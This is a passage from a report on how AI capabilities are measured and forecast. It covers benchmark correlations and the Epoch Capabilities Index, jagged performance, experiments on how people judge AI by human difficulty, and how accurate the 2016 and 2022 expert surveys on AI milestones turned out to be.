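All of these shares are higher than the typical human figure. But the results aren't unanimous. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, although comprehension still correlated with the other two (0.51 and 0.43). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but also found that models that did better on one knowledge test than their general level would predict tended to do so on another.

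The percentages are high partly because of which models researchers include. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the first reasoning models. The later models were generally much better than the early ones across tasks, which would produce high correlations between abilities even if the abilities were unrelated. The models also learned from much of the same internet text, and their developers aimed at the same benchmarks.

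Comparing models of similar age avoids some of this problem. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but says the data can't confirm it because the later group contains only four models. With so few models, one factor would often explain about that much even if the scores were unrelated.

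Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. These figures have the same problem with release dates, but a model that does better than another at mathematics will usually do better at coding too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This agreement led Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to combine 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the ability model but gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because scores rise faster with ability on some benchmarks than on others.

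Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so the method relies on models that link one benchmark to another. Here is an invented example in which both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0:

- An old model takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is 0.
- A second model scores 90% on the old test, so its ability is 2.2. It scores 20% on a new test, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3.6.
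- A third model takes only the new test and scores 60%, so its ability is 4.0.

The first and third models never took the same test, but comparing each with the second places them four units apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method in detail. Estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the fitting procedure did not use dates.

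Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index therefore partly tracks the same thing as measurements based on human working time.

Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability instead of particular skills. A specialised model can excel in its own field and still score low, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it for the benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of the intervals comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as with IQ, so a 10-point gain may not be the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale.

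The index's difficulty ratings come entirely from AI models' results, which is its most important limitation for judging whether AI can do what people find easy. A benchmark counts as hard if models fail it, even if every child would pass. A high score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do any particular thing that people find easy.

### Better at both, or good at both

The analyses of benchmark scores support the claim that models that are better at one task are also better at others. They don't support the claim that a model that can do a task people find hard can also do one they find easy. People often confuse these two claims about general ability.

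Suppose three models take a set of olympiad problems and one of two sets of children's puzzles. All the scores are invented.

| Model | Olympiad problems | Puzzle set 1 | Puzzle set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 100% |

The correlation between the olympiad scores and the scores on set 1 is 0.997, so a factor analysis would find an extremely strong general factor. Yet the best model fails 70% of the puzzles in set 1. Every score on set 2 is 70 points higher, but the correlation is still 0.997, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. A correlation measures whether the scores rise together, but not how high they are. To predict whether model C can do the puzzles, a forecaster also needs to know how hard they are for machines.

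The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had trouble putting people and models on one scale. As *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains, most people score nearly perfectly on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. A scale with one ability score per test-taker can't represent this, because whoever has the higher score should do better on both tests.

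The lab first excluded eight benchmarks that people find easy from its single scale. It then built a version with four separate abilities, which was much better at predicting scores it had not been fitted to. On scientific knowledge, the best models outscored every human group, including committees of experts. Their top score on the hardest set of GPQA questions was 94.6%, against 81.2% for experts in the field. On abstract puzzles, the best models in late August 2026 probably did somewhat better than the average person but worse than experts.

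These placements are uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Four of the ten runs of the fitting procedure placed the best models below the average person on the puzzles. The lab also thinks its science tests mostly reward broad recall, because every model since 2023 beats the human groups on them. But the raw scores also show the basic conflict between the two orders, so it doesn't depend on the fit.

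### How a good average can hide failures

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this unevenness "jagged intelligence". It occurs within a single kind of work as well as between kinds. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

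Gans models mathematically how this could happen. He imagines tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI system knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between neighboring known answers.

The expected squared error at any point in a gap is the product of the point's distances from the two ends, divided by the length of the gap. This is (1 × 1) / 2 = 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long, and (4 × 4) / 8 = 2 in the middle of one 8 units long.

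Gans illustrates what this means for users with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a system's weak areas more often than a simple average over its gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which halves the expected error. The user still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the system is more reliable but just as uneven.

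In the full model, the lengths of the gaps are random. If the average gap equals the longest gap a user can tolerate, Gans's formula puts 74% of tasks in gaps that are too long. Halving the average gap reduces this share to 41%, a second halving to 9%, and a third to 0.3%. Failures become rare, but no finite amount of knowledge eliminates them.

Gans's model doesn't connect the gaps to human difficulty. A task any child can do might be far from the system's existing knowledge, while an olympiad problem might be very close to it. Because the model assumes this, it shows how jagged performance could arise but isn't evidence that it does arise this way. Gans also assumes that knowledge is, on average, equally dense everywhere. If developers add knowledge mainly where there are already benchmarks and paying customers, gaps elsewhere will close more slowly than his formula implies.

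In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for an explanation by experimenting with a game in which every correct answer is known. In each round, a small neural network saw four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The total weight in slot 1 could be low, medium or high. The chances for the next round depended on whether the most recent non-medium total in slot 1 was low or high. To predict those chances well, the network had to judge the total in slot 1 and remember the relevant earlier round.

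Tsiokos trained networks only to make this prediction, then tested whether a simple classifier could work out the totals from the networks' internal activity. The classifier was right 97% to 98% of the time for slot 1, but only 5% to 10% of the time for the other slots, which didn't affect the prediction. The networks had learned the harder task without learning the general skill of adding up slots.

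On ordinary games, the average error in the predictions was less than a thirtieth of the maximum allowed for a pass. But on some specially constructed games, the predicted chances were as far off as if the network had stored "low" instead of "high". Mistakes about slot 1 occurred mostly near the boundaries between low, medium and high. Giving the networks the exact totals removed many of these mistakes, but some failures remained.

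This is a fairly direct case of a system doing well at a task without fully mastering a simpler one that the task builds on. But the networks were very small, with only a few dozen internal units, and they did not need to learn the totals for the other four slots. A language model encounters addition in so many contexts that learning it properly is much more useful. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

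### Whether the gaps close by themselves

Someone who trusts the general factor can accept that current systems are jagged and still expect the gaps to close as general ability rises. That reply works only if the gaps close fast enough to matter. In the invented example, the better models did solve more of the puzzles, but they improved slowly. If the scores for set 1 continued along the same straight line, a model with a perfect olympiad score would still solve only about a third of the puzzles.

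Some of AI's weaknesses at tasks people find easy do seem to be shrinking. The top score for reading clocks has nearly quadrupled since the first test. The Policy Lab projects that the best models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. It sees no sign of a slowdown in its data, but its projections have wide intervals and depend on recent progress continuing.

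These trends don't show why the scores rise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

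An AI system that succeeds at a hard task may or may not be able to do easier ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to continue text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch's analysis found that one factor explains about half of the differences between models. A second, much smaller factor, which was only borderline significant, separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at tasks that involve acting on a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

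Two other studies also suggest that gaps don't always close by themselves. In Tan and colleagues' study, the strongest models failed on rotated shapes, as did the weakest. In one of Tsiokos's experiments, a network that added up slots perfectly began to make mistakes after a single step of further training on the prediction. Progress on the harder task had damaged the easier skill, at least in this very small network.

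The difference between the two worlds matters most for tasks that nobody is working on. In the deep world, a forecaster can expect a gap to close once models are capable enough, even if no developer has noticed it, whereas in the contingent world the gap may stay open until someone publishes a benchmark for it and developers train for it.

Epoch suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not seen in training. If models' scores on it correlate with their general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch points out two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which biases the selection.

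A better test would also look at how high the scores are, since scores can correlate strongly even when models fail most of the tasks. Researchers could collect many kinds of task that nearly everyone finds easy, publish a random half of them as benchmarks, and keep the other half secret. Then, for several years, they would test each new model on both halves.

If general ability closes the gaps, scores on both halves should approach human scores at about the same rate. Among models released within a few months of each other, those with higher index scores should also do better on the secret tasks. If the gaps close only when developers work on them, scores should rise faster on the published half. Scores on the secret half might also rise with the index but level off far below human scores. The index would then still show which model is better at the easy tasks, but not whether any model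 can do them reliably.

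## Whether people judge AI by human difficulty

Someone who expects an AI system that won an olympiad medal to be able to read clocks is applying the ability model with human difficulty scores. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for predicting an AI system's performance from what people find hard or easy. They tested for it in three experiments, two with school mathematics problems and one with a parenting chatbot.

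### How one result changes expectations

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0). The observer then sees the agent attempt one task, which is either easy (difficulty -1) or hard (difficulty 2). The ability model gives the probability of the observed result for a strong agent and for a weak one. Because the observer started with equal odds, the probability that the agent is strong is now the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

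| Result | Chance for a strong agent | Chance for a weak agent | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 4.7% | 26.9% | 15% |
| Passes the easy task | 95.3% | 73.1% | 57% |
| Fails the hard task | 50% | 88.1% | 36% |
| Passes the hard task | 50% | 11.9% | 81% |

Failing the easy task should lower the observer's estimate of the agent's ability more than failing the hard one, because strong agents hardly ever fail easy tasks. Passing the hard task should raise the estimate a lot, because weak agents rarely manage it. Before seeing any result, the observer should give the agent a 31% chance of passing a second hard task. That chance should drop to 18% if the agent fails the easy task and 26% if it fails the hard one, and rise to 43% if it passes the hard one.

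This reasoning is sound when the agent is a person and the difficulties are right. But suppose the agent is an AI system for which the difficulties are swapped, so the task people find easy has difficulty 2 and the task they find hard has difficulty -1. Failing the first task should lower the chance that the system is strong only to 36%, and passing the second should raise it only to 57%. An observer who uses the human difficulties will overreact to both results, estimating 15% after the failure and 81% after the pass.

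Dreyfuss and Raux also allow for partial projection. In their model, an observer estimates a task's difficulty for AI as λ times its human difficulty plus (1 - λ) times its true difficulty for AI, where λ runs from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.5, the observer in the example puts the first task's difficulty at 0.5, halfway between -1 and 2. If the system fails that task, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is strong falls to 23%.

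### Expectations about school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong, with about 42 answers per problem on average. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. But it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of human difficulty, including the level that nearly everyone solved. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT was right.

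In the first experiment, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other. All participants first tried the problems themselves, and accurate estimates earned them more money.

On average, participants expected a success rate of 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for a person. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the problems people find easiest to 65% on the hardest, while those for a person fell from about 85% to 30%. Each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem lowered the expected success rate by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

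These figures suggest that people project human difficulty onto AI about half as strongly as they apply it to other people. The true ratio may be higher, because estimates can't go above 100% and 43% of those for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, which leaves less room for differences between problems. Dreyfuss and Raux also compared the estimates for ChatGPT with those of the most optimistic tenth of participants who judged a person. The drop per 10 points was nearly the same, at 3.2 and 3.5 points. Participants may have thought that human difficulty matters almost as much for machines as for people, but that machines are better at mathematics overall. However, participants had just worked on each problem, which may have led them to give its difficulty more weight in their estimates.

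As in the worked example, the participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved one very hard problem. Next they saw a result on a different problem, either easy or hard, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

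For ChatGPT, the fitted slopes imply that success on a hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. In the worked example, the gaps are nearly equal, at 9 and 8 points. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also learn more from a task that resembles the one they have to predict. The problem to predict was always hard, so either result on a hard problem would count for more. This would widen the gap between successes and narrow the gap between failures.

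### Giving AI all of the work or none of it

Projection should also affect which tasks people give to AI. The second experiment used "blue" problems, mostly from lower grades, and "green" problems, mostly from high school. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. The best choice was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

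Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully can't settle on that choice, and the ability model shows why. If human ability is set to 0, people's success rates put the blue problems at difficulty -1.27 and the green ones at 1.21. A manager who tries the AI only on green problems sees it solve 66%, which implies an ability of 1.87. An agent of that ability should solve 96% of the blue problems, so the manager gives the AI those too.

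The AI now solves 66% of both kinds, and the single ability that best fits these results is about 0.9. An AI with that ability would solve 90% of blue problems and 42% of green ones, both better than people manage, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything. Comparing the AI's 66% on blue problems with people's 78% would reveal the mistake, but this manager thinks only in terms of overall ability. A manager who tried the AI only on blue problems would make the opposite mistake. They would infer an ability of -0.60, expect the AI to solve 14% of the green problems, and stop using it.

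Participants in the experiment chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each choice they saw whether the problem was solved. They then chose who would attempt a final set of ten problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a nameless "black box".

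In the final choice, 34% of the people who used Morgan gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of those who used the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group. By the end, people's expectations for the two kinds of problem were correlated in the Morgan group but not in the black box group. This supports the idea that a human-like presentation encourages projection.

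Most participants evidently didn't project fully, since a majority divided the work correctly even with Morgan. The improvement in choices is less certain than the drop in full adoption, because an earlier sample of 309 people showed only the drop. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample misjudged which problems humans find hard, so they told the second sample which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. The black box also lowered expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

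Dreyfuss and Raux also extend their theory to AI that improves over time. People who fully project human difficulty onto AI start using it too late, because weak results on one kind of task make them doubt it on the other. Once they start, they use it for too many tasks.

### Errors that no person would make

The third experiment was about similarity rather than difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it picks the wrong match, a parent gets a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where to install the seat, or which baby food to buy. Both answers are equally useless, but the first is a misreading a person might make, while the second is much stranger.

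Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three had helpful answers and the last two had useless ones. About half of the parents saw useless answers that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw answers that were just as useless but less reasonable. The less reasonable answers reduced parents' belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust in it by 75% more.

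Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the less reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the size of the effect on use is uncertain.

According to Dreyfuss and Raux, a strange error is no more informative about Dewey's overall quality than a reasonable one, because Dewey always picks the answer with the highest matching score. Most of its answers are very useful. But the parents didn't know how the matching worked, and a person who gives baffling answers is usually less competent than one who slightly misreads a question, so their reaction was a sensible guess. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because it may be rational for a user with little other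 information to start from how people would perform.

### From one question to another

Each of these experiments stayed within one subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) also studied inferences from one subject to another. It collected 18,972 judgments about pairs of questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and arithmetic. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get one question right, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

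For most randomly chosen pairs, respondents changed nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is because people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics, but much less related to ability in literature. If so, people credit AI with several abilities instead of a single general ability. This conflicts somewhat with the 2023 experiment in which participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated.

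To study when people revise their expectations, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict revisions from the text of the questions. The predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of their examples, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Likewise, in the worked example, passing the easy task raises the chance that the agent is strong only from 50% to 57%, while failing it lowers the chance to 15%. Vafa and colleagues warn that this reading of their examples doesn't hold universally.

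Wrong inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

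The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared the results of eight models with predictions of what people would expect from them. GPT-4 was the closest match of the eight when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst when wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would have to be 99% sure before relying on a model. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

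However, the scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. The scores depend almost entirely on how likely people thought a model was to succeed on the questions it got wrong, and that estimate averaged slightly above 60% for both models. Vafa and colleagues estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions, so such a small difference could be partly chance. Respondents also did not know which model they were judging, and might have expected something different from GPT-4 if they had.

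Other evidence also suggests that people carry expectations about an AI from one kind of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. Participants who ended one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher than other participants started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

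Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task, but some carry-over between tasks makes sense if an AI system's abilities are related. They also found that, within a task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The worked example follows Bayes' rule exactly, so it probably overstates how much a single result would change most people's estimates.

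### Lower expectations, similar bids

Strange errors made parents less likely to choose the chatbot, but projection may not always affect behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes in a more complicated layout. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

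Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the software drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid that price instead of their bid. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It hardly depended on which diagrams the tool had failed on, averaging 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

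In a supplementary survey, errors on simple diagrams did reduce expectations more (p = 0.036). But the survey asked about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so it is only indirect evidence of what people expected from this tool.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can easily see it. Participants who noticed the pattern could also have bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, which would leave the average bid about the same. The difference in difficulty was also fairly mild. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most people can draw either. Anthis and colleagues planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they may have missed a smaller one.

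In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors if the errors were on simple diagrams. If that result holds up, people familiar with AI may be less prone to judge it by human difficulty, which would matter a great deal for professional forecasters.

### From ordinary users to forecasters

All of these experiments tested ordinary users, who had little information about the system they were judging. Forecasters usually know much more, including how recent models have scored and how fast scores have risen. The model that Dreyfuss and Raux use to explain projection implies that such knowledge should reduce it. In that model, people start from human difficulty and combine it with a noisy impression of how hard the task is for AI. The weight on human difficulty is

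λ = s² / (s² + h²)

where s is the typical error in the impression, and h is how far people think AI difficulty typically lies from human difficulty. If s and h are equal, λ is 0.5. A forecaster whose impression is twice as accurate, with half the typical error, would put a weight of only 0.2 on human difficulty.

The same formula gives a reason to suspect that forecasters project human difficulty onto AI on some questions. Many long-range forecasts are about tasks that no AI system can yet do at all. Even an expert may have only a vague impression of how hard such a task is for machines, so s is large and λ is close to 1.

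Another limit is the age of the AI models. ChatGPT 3.5 failed a fifth of the school problems, but two leading models made no mistakes on the children's mathematics items in the study by Tan and colleagues. If a current model solved nearly all of the TIMSS problems, people who judge it by human difficulty would mainly underestimate it on the hard problems and no longer overestimate it much on the easy ones. People's expectations may have changed too, and Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating such surveys as users learn more about what language models can do.

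The experiments also concerned what systems could do at the time, whereas forecasters predict when systems will be able to do a task. Their dates depend on beliefs about investment and the speed of progress as well as difficulty. A forecaster who predicted too late a date for the olympiad gold medal may have been thinking of how few people win one, or may have extended a slow trend in AI scores. The date alone doesn't show which, though forecasters' written reasons may help.

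The experiments therefore make it plausible that forecasters project human difficulty onto AI, particularly when they have little direct evidence about machines. They don't show how often forecasters do this or how many years it adds to or subtracts from their forecasts.

### A direct test with forecasters

To test whether people judge AI by human difficulty, researchers could ask professional forecasters, AI researchers and members of the public to predict when AI will be able to do each of 40 tasks that current systems fail. Everyone would see the same full tasks and AI scores, but different information about how well people do on them. All of this information could be true, because human success rates depend on who takes the test. For a geometry problem, for example, half of the participants might learn that 5% of the general public solves it, and the other half that 80% of mathematics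 students do.

The problem is equally hard for a machine whichever description of human difficulty a group is given, so the two groups should forecast similar dates. If the median date is 2030 in the first group and 2028 in the second, the description has shifted the forecast by two years. Random assignment would make it unlikely that the groups differed much for other reasons.

The researchers could also repeat the updating experiment with dates. Forecasters would predict when AI will succeed at a task, learn about a new AI result on another task, and then predict the date again. The researchers would use the records of existing models to find results that predict success on the first task equally well but come from tasks that differ in human difficulty. If forecasters shifted their dates earlier by a larger amount after successes on tasks that people find hard, projection would be the likely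 explanation.

It is reasonable to rely on human difficulty to some extent, since it often helps predict which of two similar tasks will be harder for a machine. The list should therefore include several tasks from each of several families, so that the researchers can see whether forecasters rely on it just as much when comparing tasks from different families, such as a maze and an arithmetic problem. As systems master the tasks, the researchers should also compare the actual dates with the forecasts. If forecasters who rely more on human difficulty between families are less accurate, projection is making their forecasts worse.

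## The order in which milestones were expected and the order in which they were reached

If forecasters rely on human difficulty, AI should have done things that few people can do long before forecasters expected, and some things that nearly everyone can do later than they expected. Surveys and tournaments since 2016 have asked people to forecast many tasks at once, so we can compare the expected order with the actual one.

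### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 of them answered. For each of 32 milestones, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. Grace told them to count a milestone as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year of deciding to, even if no laboratory would choose to.

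In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023. The table shows 11 of the milestones he compared, with the two mathematical ones updated to late 2026. "Not by 2023" means only that AI hadn't reached the milestone when he checked.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
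| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
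| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best humans in a 5K race | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Probably by 2026 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The order the researchers expected only partly matched the order of human difficulty. They put winning the World Series of Poker first, and got the year right, even though very few people could win it. The end of their list looks much closer to the human order. The three latest dates went to some of the rarest achievements on the list: publishable theorems, the Putnam (a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates) and a novel that becomes a New York Times bestseller, which they expected in 2046.

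Proofs that OpenAI announced in September and October 2026 met the theorem milestone about 40 years early. A strict judge could object that the milestone included thinking up the theorems as well as proving them, and OpenAI had given its systems the problems. The Putnam entry is an inference from those proofs and the 2025 olympiad gold medals. It relies on both tasks consisting of writing mathematical proofs, since success at a hard task can be a poor guide to success at an easier one. The survey question was also only whether a laboratory could do it.

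### The right number of milestones, but often the wrong ones

An analyst who scored the survey in February 2023 judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The researchers' forecasts had implied about nine, so they were nearly right about the total.

The analyst also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. He then recalculated the score with all the dates moved earlier or later, and again with the dates shuffled at random among the milestones.

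| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

A bolder or more cautious panel would have done worse, so the overall pace the panel predicted was about right. The shuffled dates did worst, which suggests that the researchers' order was better than a random one, although the analyst tried only one shuffle.

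The order the researchers expected was not much better than a random one. They had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by the cut-off date. AI had reached four of these: winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions. The four it had not reached were folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training. AI had also reached six milestones that the median researcher did not expect until 2026, including writing Python and transcribing speech.

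Four of the eight milestones considered most likely had been reached, as had six of the other 24. The four misses and six surprises nearly cancel out in the total, so the forecasts look very good when we only count milestones. A government that planned around the total would have prepared well for the amount of change but badly for which jobs it affected.

By late 2026 the researchers' expected order looked less accurate than it had in early 2023. They had expected publishable theorems and the Putnam to be far off, and in early 2023 those forecasts still looked right because AI had reached neither milestone. It has since reached both far earlier than they expected.

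### Disputed outcomes and tasks nobody attempted

A score like this depends on many small judgments. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players and beat some professionals, but it didn't reliably beat the very best. The analyst first counted it as a success, then decided it wasn't one. He made the opposite change on whether AI could explain its moves in a game. Those two changes moved the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. If he had also accepted a chatbot that came out just after his cut-off, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. The versions with dates 1.5 times earlier or later would still have done worse, at 0.29 each.

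His method was also slightly unfair to the researchers. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, though they would presumably have given a higher number.

The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, but it still hadn't by 2023. The game suits machine learning well because it has simple inputs and an obvious score. The analyst thinks AI failed mainly because no laboratory seriously tried.

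Under Grace's definition, a task that a laboratory could do but ignores still counts as feasible, but the analyst could only count what companies had done and made public. He guessed that a year of real effort would have had a 40% to 50% chance of achieving two of four neglected milestones, among them Angry Birds and laundry, though he put little weight on this guess. If those two had been feasible, six of the researchers' eight favourites would have counted as met instead of four, and their predicted order would look fairly accurate.

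Neglect can't explain the errors in mathematics, because those milestones arrived early.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, only 45 of whom had answered the first time. The new forecasts were much less accurate. According to Alexander, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the new median forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success that soon.

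AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this to happen in 2027. A question about something that has already happened might confuse people, so ChatGPT is a fairer test. It came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

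The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the actual order. AI had reached few of the milestones when Alexander calculated this, so most of the actual order was still unknown, but nothing in the result suggests that the researchers knew which tasks AI would be able to do next.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were reporting how hard a task felt rather than predicting a date. In both surveys, respondents put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away, and very hard ones decades away. In the six years between the surveys, the median forecast date moved back by three years. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right in the first survey if the event happens six years later, but wrong if asked again just before it happens. If he is right, some of the accuracy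 of the 2016 forecasts was luck.

The first survey also showed signs of this. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked separately when they would be able to do so for every occupation. The median answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

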